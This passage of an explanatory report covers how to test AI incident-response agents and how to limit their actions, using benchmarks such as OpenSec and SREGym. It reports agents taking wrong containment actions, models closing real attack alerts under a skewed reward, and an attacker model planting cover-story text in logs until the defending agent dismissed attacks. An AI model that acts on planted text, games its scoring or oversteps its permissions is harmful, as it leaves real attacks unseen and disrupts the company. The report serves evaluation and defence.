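These figures measure completeness, not how often an agent makes false statements, since a statement with inadequate citations may still be true. Wang and colleagues also compared separate runs with and without the missing sources, so ordinary variation between runs may account for some of the 35.5%. Even so, a good result with today's logs may not hold after the retailer drops a log source to save money.

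### Results on operations benchmarks

Most operations benchmarks break one part of a demonstration application and ask the agent which part is at fault. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent broad comparison, with 90 cases from eight public collections. It counts an answer as correct if the first component the agent names is the faulty one.

The best combinations of agent and model were right in about 87% of cases. Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, scored 87.0% with GPT-6.1 Sol, 86.7% with GPT-6 Astra and 85.6% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With three cheaper or mid-range models, simple agents that let the model decide how to investigate averaged 65% to 77%. Published agents built specifically for diagnosis averaged 16% to 53%.

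In one case that helps explain the difference, a shop's inventory service became unreachable. The shopping-cart service recorded hundreds of errors as it tried to connect, while the inventory service recorded none because no requests reached it. Codex and another simple agent searched the logs, found "connection refused" and correctly named the inventory service. A specialised agent followed a fixed procedure that did not include checking the logs, and it blamed the cart service. The retailer should therefore be careful about making its own troubleshooting checklist compulsory for an agent.

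*SREGym* runs its applications live, so agents can try things and see what happens. It contains 90 faults, and the agents diagnosed between 38.1% and 72.6% of them correctly, depending on the agent, the model and the amount of unrelated disturbance. Adding brief, harmless disturbances such as short network delays made every agent less accurate. The accuracy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fell from 72.6% to 62.6%. *SREGym* used Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, so its scores probably understate what the newest models can do.

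*ITBench-AA* (2026), from Artificial Analysis and IBM, is a recent version of another benchmark, ITBench. It has 59 incidents that people wrote based on real events. The leading models scored below 50% when it appeared in May, but newer models have come out since.

Differences between the tests make it hard to say how accurate an agent would be at a particular company. All of them also leave out things that matter at the retailer:

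- **False alarms.** In the collection of 90 cases, every case contains a real fault and the agent knows roughly when it happened. At the retailer, about 9,990 of the 10,000 daily alerts need no repair.
- **Messy incidents.** Bi and colleagues excluded cases with several faults, incomplete data or trouble already under way beforehand. They had good reasons, because such cases are hard to score, but companies still have to deal with them.
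- **Realistic surroundings.** *SREGym*'s developers criticise AIOpsLab and the original ITBench for mostly placing a single application fault in an otherwise healthy system. They also point out that repeatedly restarting services could "solve" 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems without fixing the fault.
- **The effects of a repair.** Artificial Analysis describes ITBench-AA as a test on saved copies of incidents, in which the agent identifies what was responsible. It does not have to repair anything.
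- **The explanation.** *TriCalRAG* (2026) asks models to decide whether logs show a problem, and to give a cause and a repair. The researchers automatically score only the first answer.

A correct answer may also be a lucky guess. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *OpenRCA 2.0* that earlier collections record the root cause but not how the fault led to the visible symptom, which lets models succeed by matching patterns. According to *DataTrace* (2026), they found that many correct answers lacked proper support. At the retailer, an agent that always blamed the latest update would often be right, and it would do well on any test where faulty updates caused most of the incidents.

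Overall scores can also mislead a company choosing between products. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) argue in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* that the method with the best combined score may not be the best on a particular system. The retailer can use public benchmarks to choose which agents to try, but it needs to test them on its own cases before deciding which one to trust.

### Replaying past incidents

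The retailer can build a test from incidents its engineers have already solved. For each one, the engineers restore the logs, measurements, traces and list of updates as they stood when the alert arrived. They must remove anything written later, since a closed ticket or a revised wiki page may reveal the cause. The agent then investigates the restored records as if the incident were new.

The engineers should also check the recorded answer, because someone writing a report in a hurry may have blamed whatever the team restarted last. If two engineers can't agree on the cause from the surviving records, the correct answer for that case is "unknown".

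A useful test needs several kinds of case:

| Case | How to prepare it | What the agent should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Real fault | Restore the records from a solved incident | The confirmed cause, with records that support it |
| False alarm | Choose alerts that engineers investigated and found harmless | No fault, and no repair |
| Missing evidence | Remove the records that prove the cause | Cause unknown, with a note of what is missing |
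| Innocent update | Choose a fault that began soon after an unrelated update | The real cause, not the update |
| Silent service | Choose a fault in a service that stopped receiving requests | The silent service, not the one reporting errors |
| Two faults | Choose an incident with two separate causes | Both causes |

The missing-evidence cases test whether the agent's confidence depends on the evidence. The engineers run a case the agent has already solved, then run it again without the decisive record. An agent that gives the same confident answer both times was probably not relying on that record. It may have had other good evidence, so an engineer should read what it cited before marking the answer wrong.

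Scoring should cover more than the final answer. Bilal and colleagues recommend evaluating the whole workflow, including the quality of the evidence, the use of tools and how well the agent's confidence matches its accuracy. The retailer can check the agent's confidence by counting how many of the diagnoses it called "90% certain" were right. If only 60% were, the retailer should not use the agent's stated confidence to decide whether it may act.

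The retailer should also keep some test cases hidden from the people who write the agent's instructions. If they rewrite the instructions until the agent passes all 200 test cases, those cases no longer show how it will handle new ones.

### Running each case more than once

An agent can solve a case on one run and fail it on the next. Bi and colleagues ran some of their agents three times on all 90 cases. Codex with GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, scored 62%, 69% and 76%. A company that ran the test only once could easily have chosen the wrong product.

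Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of being right on each run, and the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of another. The chance that it is right eight times running is:

0.9⁸ = 0.43, or 43%

So an agent with a high average will, more often than not, make at least one mistake in eight runs. Repeating a case also uncovers occasional failures. If the agent fails a case in one run out of five, the failure will show up in three runs only 49% of the time, but in ten runs 89% of the time. The retailer should therefore run a case more often when a wrong answer could lead to a serious action, such as isolating the payment server.

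Repeated runs of the same case are rarely independent. GPT-6.1 Sol was right in 87% of cases with Codex. If every run had an independent 87% chance of success, about 34% of cases would be right in some of the three runs and wrong in others. Bi and colleagues observed this in only 7% to 8% of cases, so the model usually got the same case right every time or wrong every time.

Asking an agent the same question again has limited value because its errors are not independent between runs. If they were, taking the majority answer from three runs would raise 90% accuracy to about 97%. A vote can't correct a mistake that the agent makes in all three runs, and the matching answers may make an engineer trust the mistake more. In one *SREGym* problem, a faulty disk caused occasional errors. The agents blamed the application's error handling, and none of the runs proposed checking the disk.

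### Shadow mode

*Shadow mode* means running the agent on live events and recording the actions it chooses without executing them. This can show how the agent copes with this week's traffic or with software installed yesterday, which past incidents can't. At the retailer, the agent can use its normal search tools, but when it tries to act, the software only records the request.

The engineers continue to handle incidents themselves. They should write down their own diagnosis before seeing the agent's, because otherwise they may just agree with it. Someone then compares the two and investigates any disagreement, since the agent will sometimes be right.

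Shadow mode tests the agent's first action well but anything after it poorly. If the agent chooses to restart the stock service and nobody restarts it, the agent can't see what the restart would have changed. An engineer may also repair the fault while the agent is still investigating, so the agent's later searches return data from a healthy system. The simplest solution is to end each case when the agent chooses its first action.

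Problems that nobody notices are harder to count. If both the agent and the engineers dismiss an attack as harmless, the comparison will show that they agree. Checking dismissed alerts at random won't help much, because a sample of 300 would probably contain no real problem. The retailer can instead look for later signs, such as customer complaints and disputed payments. It can also create small, controlled faults and see whether the agent finds them.

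Microsoft advises watching an agent's proposals for two to four weeks, which would give the retailer 140 to 280 real problems. If the agent diagnosed all 280 correctly, the retailer could be 95% confident that the agent's error rate was no more than about 1.1%. With ten real problems a day, that could still mean a mistake roughly every nine days. The retailer would also learn little from four quiet weeks about how well the agent would do on the busiest shopping day of the year.

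### How many trials are enough

The calculation behind that 1.1% also applies to wrong actions. Suppose the agent takes no wrong action in *n* trials, where a trial is one alert and wrongly closing a real problem counts as a wrong action. If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of getting *n* clean results is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

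*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large

If an agent makes no errors in 3,000 trials, the upper limit on its error rate is about 0.1%. An agent with a higher error rate would complete fewer than one in 20 tests of that length without an error. An agent with an error rate of 0.1% that handles 10,000 alerts a day would still make about 10 errors daily.

| Trials with no wrong action | Upper limit on the error rate | Errors this allows per day | Time to check, at 3 minutes each |
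|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 15 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 150 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 1,500 hours |

These are upper limits, and the agent may be much better, but the retailer has no evidence that it is. A single mistake in 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%, or 16 errors a day.

Checking the answers is the most expensive part of the test. Bi and colleagues put the cost of running Codex with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at about five cents per case, so 3,000 runs would cost around $150. If an engineer spends three minutes checking each result, the checking takes nearly 19 eight-hour working days.

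The mix of alerts matters as much as the number. A random sample of 3,000 alerts at the retailer would contain only about three real problems, so an agent that dismissed every alert would be right 99.9% of the time but miss every real problem. The retailer should calculate separate upper limits on the agent's error rate for harmless alerts and for real problems. If the test includes only 60 real problems and the agent gets them all right, the limit for real problems is about 5%, however many harmless alerts it has also handled correctly.

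### When the calculation is too optimistic

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the alerts the agent will face later. Both assumptions often fail.

**Several alerts share a cause.** One broken database may set off forty alerts, and if the agent misunderstands the database, it may get all forty wrong. The retailer should therefore count separate incidents rather than alerts. In an extreme case, 3,000 alerts might come from only 75 faults, with forty alerts each. The retailer would then have 75 independent trials rather than 3,000, and the upper limit would rise from 0.1% to about 4%.

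**The test repeats the same cases.** Running 300 incidents ten times each gives 3,000 results, but these are not 3,000 independent trials. The repeats measure how consistent the agent is on those 300 incidents and give little evidence of how well it would diagnose an unfamiliar one.

An agent tested in June may face a different mix of problems in December, because new software, new suppliers and seasonal sales produce alerts that the test did not contain.

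An attacker who plants false telemetry looks for records that the agent misreads. If the agent reliably misreads one kind of record, the attacker can exploit that weakness repeatedly, even if the agent was almost perfect on ordinary alerts.

### Testing again after a change

A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and data sources tested. Changing any of them can change the agent's answers, so the retailer should rerun its stored cases after every change. If a supplier can replace the model without notice, the retailer should ask for a fixed version or at least for advance warning.

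Engineers should compare the old and new versions case by case, because a new version can solve more cases overall and still fail some that the old one solved. Suppose the old version solved 180 of 200 cases and the new one solves 182. The new one may have solved 14 that the old one missed and failed 12 that the old one solved. If those 12 include the theft of customers' passwords, the retailer may reasonably reject the update.

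Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern when log sources changed. When GPT-5.6 Luna had only the records from computers and servers, its share of actions with adequate citations rose from 24.4% to 43.9%, but its reports supported only half of the actions they had supported before.

Rerunning the stored cases may be enough after a small change to the agent's instructions. A new model should also go back into shadow mode, because it may make kinds of mistakes that the old cases weren't chosen to catch.

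### The argument that models improve quickly

Someone at the retailer may object that it's pointless to spend months measuring an agent's mistakes when the next model will make fewer of them. Agents have improved considerably. The best agent solved 11.34% of the failures in the original *OpenRCA*, while the best agents now solve about 87% of the 90 cases that Bi and colleagues assembled, 14 of which come from that collection. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

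There is good evidence that a stronger model can improve an agent's reliability as well as its average score. With Luna, 32% to 36% of cases had mixed results across three runs, depending on the agent design. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the stronger model, the range was 7% to 8%.

However, a company will miss this difference if it looks only at each model's best run. Luna solved 84% to 86% of the cases at least once in three runs, only 2 to 7 percentage points fewer than Sol, but it solved only about half of them all three times. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, similarly estimates two time horizons for a model, the length of task it completes half the time and the shorter length it completes 80% of the time. Even the stricter figure allows one failure in five, which is far too many for an agent that can isolate servers without asking.

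The remaining errors may also be the hardest to remove. GPT-6 Astra did no better than Sol with Codex, although it ranks higher on a general index of model ability. Giving Sol more time to reason raised its score by only about 2 percentage points. Some of the unsolved cases may be mislabelled or lack the evidence needed to solve them, so 87% could be close to the highest score possible on this collection. Bi and colleagues couldn't afford to test some other leading models, such as Fable, Opus and Argon, which might do better.

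If the 87% also held for the retailer's ten real problems a day, the agent would misdiagnose one or two of them. That would be acceptable for an assistant whose work an engineer checks. The benchmark contains no false alarms, so it doesn't measure how the agent would treat the other 9,990 alerts.

Models are improving rapidly, which is a good reason to make testing easy to repeat. One of the faster agents in the comparison took 45 seconds per case with Sol. At that speed, 28 copies could work through 3,000 stored cases in about 80 minutes. The retailer could try a new model on the day it comes out, but would still need several weeks to see how the model handles live alerts.

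## Deciding how much evidence an automatic action needs

Testing shows how often an agent is right overall. Before the agent isolates a server, the retailer also needs to know how likely that particular alert is to be real, and how likely it must be to justify the action. The retailer can estimate both with simple arithmetic.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose the retailer's tests show that the agent recognises 95% of real problems and wrongly flags 2% of harmless alerts. On an ordinary day, with 10 real problems among 10,000 alerts, the average result would be:

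| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real problem | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | 199.8 | 9,790.2 | 9,990 |
| All alerts | 209.3 | 9,790.7 | 10,000 |

Only 9.5 of the 209.3 flags, or 4.5%, concern a real problem, even though the agent is right about 98% of all alerts. This happens because the *base rate*, the share of all alerts that concern a real problem, is only 0.1%. There are 999 harmless alerts for every real one, so even a small error rate among the harmless ones produces far more flags than the real problems do.

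Detecting more of the real problems would hardly raise the share of flags that point to real problems. If the agent caught all ten, that share would be 4.8%. If it instead cut its wrong flags from 2% of harmless alerts to 0.2%, the share would rise to 32%.

The base rate also differs between kinds of alert. Suppose one rule fires 50 times a day and five of those alerts are real. With the same error rates, 84% of the agent's flags on that rule would be real. The retailer can find such rules in its old tickets, and should calculate the share of flags that are real separately for each rule with enough history.

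### The threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability that the problem is real, *B* the loss that a right action prevents, and *C* the cost of a wrong action. Compared with doing nothing, acting is worth on average:

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

This is positive when:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose that isolating a healthy payment server costs the retailer $40,000 in lost orders, while isolating a compromised one prevents a $400,000 theft. Isolation is then worthwhile only if the probability that the server is compromised exceeds 40,000 / 440,000, or 9.1%. If only 4.5% of flags are real, isolating the server on every flag would lose the retailer about $20,000 each time on average. The agent should therefore not isolate the server on a flag alone, even though the possible theft would cost ten times as much as the interruption.

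Other actions have other thresholds. The costs below are invented, but the retailer could estimate its own in the same way.

| Action | Cost if wrong | Loss prevented if right | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock a staff account for 15 minutes | $200 | $50,000 | 0.4% |
| Restart the checkout service | $500 | $20,000 | 2.4% |
| Isolate the payment server | $40,000 | $400,000 | 9.1% |
| Tell a supplier to stop all deliveries | $100,000 | $100,000 | 50% |

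Nobody will know these costs exactly, but rough figures are often enough. If the theft would cost between $200,000 and $800,000, the threshold for isolating the payment server is between 4.8% and 16.7%. Wherever the true cost falls in that range, a probability of 4.5% is too low to justify isolating the server and 32% is high enough.

*B* should include only what the action would prevent. If the intruder has already copied the customer records, isolating the server prevents much less. *C* can grow as the agent repeats an action. Isolating one of six checkout servers slows the shop, but isolating all six closes it.

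*Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) proposes that agents make the same comparison in writing. An agent that takes a containment action must cite concrete evidence such as log records, weigh security against business interruption, and predict what would happen if it did nothing. These three requirements correspond roughly to *p*, *C* and *B*.

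### Why the model should not set the threshold

If the retailer asks the model whether to isolate the server, the answer may depend on how the question is worded. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) asked DeepSeek whether to shut a system down immediately during a suspected ransomware attack, and got inconsistent answers to yes-or-no questions that all meant the same thing. The study illustrates this with only five responses, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

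A model's stated confidence is also a poor substitute for *p*. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* simulated attacks on a large company and assessed models' stated confidence using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a stated probability and what happened. Lower is better. Flash-Lite scored 0.25, the same as saying "50%" every time, and Gemini 4 scored 0.18. A small model that the researcher trained for the task stated 90% confidence in every answer, because all its training examples used that figure.

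The retailer should therefore estimate *p* from records of how often similar flags turned out to be real attacks. If 60 of the last 200 flags with the same combination of evidence were real, *p* is about 30%, whatever confidence the model outputs.

### Closing an alert is an action too

An agent that closes an alert may remove a real attack from the analysts' queue. In one experiment in the same simulation, the software that combined weak warning signs first detected 39 attacks. The models then closed about 90% of the false alerts, but they also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of those attacks, depending on the model, so the analysts would never have seen those attacks.

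The scores used in training also imply a threshold for closing alerts. The researcher gave a small model +1 for closing a harmless alert and −1 for closing an attack. Sending an alert to a person scored 0 if it was harmless and +0.5 if it was an attack. If *p* is the probability that an alert is an attack, and we ignore the smaller scores for citing evidence, closing the alert has an expected score of (1 − *p*) − *p* and sending it to a person has an expected score of 0.5*p*. Closing therefore scores higher on average when *p* is below 40%.

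Few security teams would want an agent to close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack. After this training, the model wrongly closed 43% to 86% of alerts from unfamiliar kinds of attack, up from 36%. The scores may explain the change, but the researcher could not confirm this. A fivefold penalty for closing an alert about a real attack reduced these errors in one training run and slightly increased them in another.

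A fixed limit on what the model could close worked better. In the complete system, alerts with a high risk score went straight to analysts, and Gemini 4 could close the others only when it stated at least 90% confidence. In three simulated periods, 25 detected attacks depended on its decision, and it removed none of them. In three new simulated periods, it removed four.

### What more evidence adds

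When a flag alone falls short of the threshold, the agent can look for more evidence. The value of a piece of evidence depends on how much more often it appears in real attacks than in harmless cases.

Suppose the retailer's network equipment records the payment server sending data to an address it has never contacted before. If this happens in 80% of real attacks and 8% of harmless cases, it is ten times as likely in a real attack. Before this evidence, the odds that the flag marked a real attack were about 1 to 21. Multiplying the first number by ten gives 10 to 21, a probability of 32%. A second independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the probability to 83%.

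*Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) describes a working system in which an agent gathers evidence about an account, taking 175 seconds on average, and ordinary software then makes the decision in about 21 milliseconds. The software uses fixed rules and *naive Bayes*, a standard calculation that multiplies the probabilities for each piece of evidence as if the pieces were independent. Engineers can inspect and adjust the software without changing the language model.

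The multiplication gives the wrong result when the pieces of evidence are not independent. If an alert reports 400 failed logins and the agent then finds the same 400 failed logins in the log, it has no new evidence. Counting them again, as evidence ten times more likely during an attack than otherwise, would wrongly raise the probability of an attack from 4.5% to 32%.

It also goes wrong when an outsider could have written the evidence. Someone who wants the retailer to cut off its own payment server could make requests that leave signs of an intrusion in its logs. If those signs are equally likely whether or not anyone has broken in, the odds stay at 1 to 21 and the probability at 4.5%.

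Attackers can also make an attack look harmless. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a language model played an attacker who rewrote text in the attack's own records, checked whether the defending model had closed the alert, and tried again if it had not. Flash-Lite wrongly closed the alerts for 19 of 46 unaltered attacks. The attacker then got it to close 22% of the other 27 on the first try and 56% within eight tries. Gemini 4 wrongly closed the alerts for four of 28 unaltered attacks. The attacker got it to close 17% of the other 24 on the first try, and three more tries did not raise that share.

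The text that worked used cover stories rather than commands. One gave a maintenance ticket number, and another described the activity as routine repair work. Most attempts failed, and more than 80% led the model to call the activity malicious. An attacker who can see the verdicts may still need only one success. Before closing an alert because of a ticket number, the retailer's agent should look up the ticket in the ticket system and check who created it.

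### The OpenSec experiment

OpenSec, a simulated intrusion from early 2026, tests whether agents wait for good evidence before containing a suspected threat. One language model plays the attacker, who sends a deceptive email, uses a stolen password, moves to another computer, reaches the company's data and tries to copy it out. Software fixes the order of these stages.

The agent under test defends the company. It can search logs and read alerts and emails. It can also isolate a computer, block a web domain or reset a user's account. It has 15 steps, and the attack continues while it investigates. Each scenario includes text the attacker has planted to influence the agent.

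Fixed rules score the agent's actions, not its written report. The agent gains one point for a correct containment and loses half a point for a wrong one. It also gains points for identifying details of the attack, and loses points for using details from planted text or taking more steps.

The original experiment ran four models through 40 episodes each:

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Containments preceded by trusted evidence | Average step of first containment |
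|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

According to *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), the test's public leaderboard, every model correctly identified the real threat when it acted. The models failed by also taking containment measures against harmless things.

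The trusted-evidence column shows how often the agent had retrieved a trusted record about its target before acting. If an agent isolates computer 42 without first reading a log that mentions it, the action fails this measure even if an intruder controls the computer. By this measure, GPT-5.2 took nearly two-thirds of its containment actions without checking the target.

GPT-5.2's mistakes included repeatedly isolating the computer that the attacker typically moves to next and blocking harmless domains used for billing and personnel records. OpenSec's developer suspects that the model acted on patterns learned in training rather than evidence from the episode. Some of these actions may be more defensible than the score implies, since a security team might reasonably isolate a computer that an intruder is about to reach.

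### What OpenSec's "false positive rate" counts

OpenSec uses "false positive rate" to mean the share of episodes with at least one wrong containment. The term usually means the share of harmless cases that a test wrongly flags, such as the 2% in the retailer's calculation. OpenSec can't measure that rate because every episode contains a real attack.

GPT-5.2 made at least one wrong containment in 82.5% of its episodes, but only roughly 31% of its containments were wrong, or about 45 for every 100 correct ones. The gap is larger when an agent takes many actions in each episode, because each action is another chance to make a mistake.

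The retailer should apply its 9.1% threshold to each action separately, because a good average can hide a group of actions that are almost always wrong. If about 69% of GPT-5.2's containments were right, its average was well above the threshold. That would be a reason to call the test too strict only if the agent had to carry out all its containments or none. It could have isolated the compromised computer without also blocking the billing domain.

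### How far to trust the result

OpenSec is the work of one developer, and its samples are small. GPT-5.2 took a wrong containment action in 33 of 40 episodes, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 18 of 40, which gives a range of 31% to 60%. The difference between those two models is probably real, but the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could easily be due to chance. The published figures also changed between versions of the paper, which is another reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

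The scoring favours cautious agents because it doesn't penalise them for missing an attack. Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of wrong containment, but it contained nothing in 15 of its 40 episodes, and the attacker reached the final stage in all 15. A company might prefer GPT-5.2's mistakes to Sonnet 4.5's failure to act. The scoring also limits the total penalty for each type of wrong action, so an agent that has reached the limit can keep blocking harmless domains without losing more points.

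The settings may also have put some models at a disadvantage. The leaderboard lists a limit of 600 tokens per response, and most models ran without extra reasoning, while Kimi K2.5 reasoned by default. More reasoning might have reduced hasty actions, although *Beyond Success Rate* found that success in defensive investigations depends more on disciplined use of tools than on the amount of reasoning. OpenSec also has no results from human analysts, so nobody knows how often an experienced person would take a wrong containment action in the same episodes.

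The leaderboard's version of 9 February 2026 covers six models and 240 episodes, and ranks the models by how often they gathered trusted evidence before acting. Depending on the model, 45% to 97.5% of episodes included at least one wrong containment. Claude Opus 4.6, which was newer than the original four models, had the highest rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6, added in a later update, gathered trusted evidence before 72.2% of its containments, compared with 39.2% for Sonnet 4.5, but still made at least one wrong containment in 92.5% of episodes. All of these models have since been replaced by newer ones, which may behave differently. The retailer shouldn't assume that the newer models show more restraint just because they are better at diagnosis.

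No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. Two later tests cover related work:

- *SecRespond* (2026) gave 23 models a saved copy of a compromised computer's disk and asked for an investigation and a repair plan. The models reliably found problems that alerts had exposed, but they struggled to find intrusions that had raised no alert.
- *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) asks agents to search live security logs and decide whether an alert deserves a closer look from a person.

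Neither shows whether an agent would isolate the wrong server. The closest comparison is an experiment in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* that automatically isolated a target if the model called it malicious with at least 80% confidence. This produced 16 isolations a day, two of them in response to harmless activity such as an engineer working on an incident. Requiring 95% confidence reduced this to 14 a day, of which 1.3 were wrong on average.

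That error rate of about one in eight is much lower than GPT-5.2's in OpenSec, but the simulated company suffered about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would. If it had a tenth as many attacks and the same harmless activity, the system would make about 1.4 correct isolations a day and two wrong ones. Even with no change in the model, most of its isolations would then be mistakes.

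### Requiring trusted evidence before an action

The retailer can turn OpenSec's measure into a rule. Before the agent isolates a server, it must retrieve at least one record that:

- identifies that server,
- shows something much more common in attacks than in normal work,
- comes from a source that the suspected attacker could not have written to, and
- does not repeat the data that triggered the alert.

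The retailer's list of inputs already shows who can write to each source. For the payment server, a suitable record might come from the network equipment and show a large transfer to an unknown address. A username containing the words "server compromised" would not qualify, and neither would a second alert based on the same login log.

The rule should state what the record has to show, such as a transfer of more than one gigabyte to an address outside the approved list. Requiring the agent only to retrieve a record is not enough, because it can read a log and ignore it, or read one that mentions the server for an unrelated reason. Software can check for the required record without using the model, and block the action if it is missing.

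If a record is missing, the agent should refer the case to a person rather than close it. The network equipment may have failed, or an intruder may have switched off its logging. The person can decide whether the remaining evidence justifies isolating the server.

### The cost of waiting

More evidence takes time to gather, and a real attacker uses that time. Suppose the network check takes four minutes, during which a real attacker does another $20,000 of damage. As before, the evidence appears in 80% of real attacks and 8% of harmless cases. In thousands of dollars, the average value of each choice compared with doing nothing is:

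Isolate at once: 400*p* − 40(1 − *p*)

Check, then isolate only if the evidence appears: 0.8 × 380*p* − 0.08 × 40(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 4.5%, checking first is worth about $10,700 per flag, while isolating at once loses about $20,000. Comparing the two for other probabilities gives three ranges:

| Probability before the check | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | Do nothing |
| 1% to 28% | Check first |
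| Above 28% | Isolate at once |

The 9.1% threshold therefore applies only when the agent has no useful check available. At a probability of 60%, checking would waste time because the result couldn't change the decision. Even if the evidence did not appear, the probability would still be about 25%, which is high enough to isolate the server.

Faster attacks make waiting more expensive. If the attacker could do $200,000 of damage in those four minutes, the agent should isolate the server at once if the probability exceeded about 13%.

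An agent usually waits longer for a person than for another search. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, automatic isolation contained attacks after a median of 8.9 minutes, compared with 28.7 minutes when people reviewed every alert. It also left people with six alerts a day to review instead of 76.

However, the human reviewers contained 32 attacks and the automatic system only 17, partly because the model had closed alerts about real attacks. Each median covers only the attacks contained by that method, so the gap between them doesn't show how much faster automation would have been on the same attacks.

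People's time costs money too. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) gives a formula for comparing partial automation with having people review every payment:

Δ*U* = *c*(*N* − *H*) − *ηV*_FA + (1 − *η*)*V*_FB − *γV*_LB

Here, *c* is the cost of one review, *N* is the number of payments and *H* is the number that people still review. Reviewers catch a share *η* of fraud. The three *V* terms are the values of the fraud that the system approves, the fraud that it blocks and the honest payments that it blocks. A share *γ* of the value of blocked honest payments counts as a loss.

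Suppose the retailer receives 1,000 payments, of which the system decides 800 and people review 200. Reviewers catch 80% of fraud. The system approves $3,000 of fraud, and reviewers would have caught $2,400 of that. It also blocks $10,000 of honest purchases, and the retailer loses a tenth of that value, or $1,000. But it blocks $5,000 of fraud, and reviewers would have missed $1,000 of that. Compared with reviewing every payment, the retailer loses a net $2,400 and saves 800 reviews, so automation saves money if a review costs more than $3. If the retailer has too few staff to review every payment, it should compare the system with what they can review.

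### Where speed should win

An agent or a fixed rule should act at once when a wrong action does little harm and is easy to undo, and a real attack would quickly get worse. At the retailer, this would include isolating an employee's laptop that is rapidly encrypting files. One person loses some working time if the alarm is false, but a few minutes' delay in a real attack could let the attacker reach shared storage. The retailer could also lock a staff account for 15 minutes after someone uses a password known to be stolen, or delay a suspicious refund for an hour.

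Fixed rules can handle many of these cases. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that uses its language model only for threats the rules don't cover. It reports that the system handled known threats as quickly as fixed rules do, and also stopped attacks that needed more investigation, including credential theft and several attackers at once. The retailer could likewise use a fixed rule for the laptop and have the agent investigate afterwards how the attacker got in.

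The agent should take more care with the payment server because isolating it by mistake stops customers from paying. It should run the four-minute check first unless the evidence is already strong. It could isolate the server without waiting for a person if the trusted record appears and the retailer's own cases confirm that such records are as informative as assumed.

Speed should count for much less when an agent is deciding whether to message a supplier. A supplier may cancel deliveries within minutes of receiving a false warning, and a correction may not restore them. Unless a delay would cause serious harm, a person should check each warning before the agent sends it.

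Companies can also treat the same action differently depending on whom it affects. The account-compromise system described earlier decides most cases automatically, but a human reviews certain managed accounts, where a mistake would do the most damage to a business. The retailer could let its agent lock an ordinary staff account immediately but require a person's approval before it locks the account its largest supplier uses to receive orders.

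## Setting permissions, approvals and limits on actions

The retailer can decide in advance how much evidence an action needs, but the agent will sometimes meet that standard and still be wrong. The harm then depends on what the retailer lets the agent do. The retailer has to decide, in this order, which tools the agent gets, which systems those tools reach, whether staff can undo each action, how many actions the agent may take in an hour, and which actions need a person's approval.

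### Instructions and enforced limits

The simplest way to limit an agent is to write "Never isolate the payment server without approval" in its instructions. The model receives this instruction in the same stream of text as the alert and the logs. The instruction makes the model less likely to isolate the server, but if the model requests it anyway, the surrounding software will carry it out. An enforced limit blocks the request regardless of the model's input or reasoning. For example, the request fails if the account that runs the tool has no permission to isolate the payment server.

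Instructions are still worth writing. In Shah's tests on harmless logs, an instruction to report without executing fixes stopped the dangerous commands. But Shah ran only 50 such trials per model, too few to rule out occasional breaches of the instruction among the retailer's 10,000 daily alerts.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, recommends running policy checks in services separate from the agent. The checks then block a forbidden action even if an attacker has taken over the agent's planning.

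Enforced limits cover only the actions somebody thought of. An engineer who forbids the agent to delete databases may forget that it can also delete the disk that stores them. A list of permitted actions is therefore safer than a list of forbidden ones.

### Which tools, on which systems

*Least privilege* means giving a program only the access its job requires. An article on DZone, a website for software developers, recommends narrow tools that each look up the answer to one approved question, such as how often a service has restarted, over a tool that runs any command. If the retailer's restart tool accepts only three service names, its engineers have three cases to think about, whereas with a command line they would have to foresee every harmful command the agent could run.

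Each tool also needs a credential, such as a password or an access token, which determines the systems the tool can reach. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) argues that giving an agent a permanent credential means trusting whatever the agent later decides to do with it. It proposes giving the power to make changes to a separate program, which would use it only for actions that carry their own certificate. The retailer can get much of the benefit more simply by giving the log-search tool a read-only credential, giving the restart tool one that works on only three services, and storing both where the agent can't read them.

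Narrow access takes work to maintain. If the retailer adds a delivery service and nobody puts it on the list, the agent can't restart it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar problem with sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. It calls them safe but high-maintenance, because engineers must configure each new capability.

### Whether staff can undo the action

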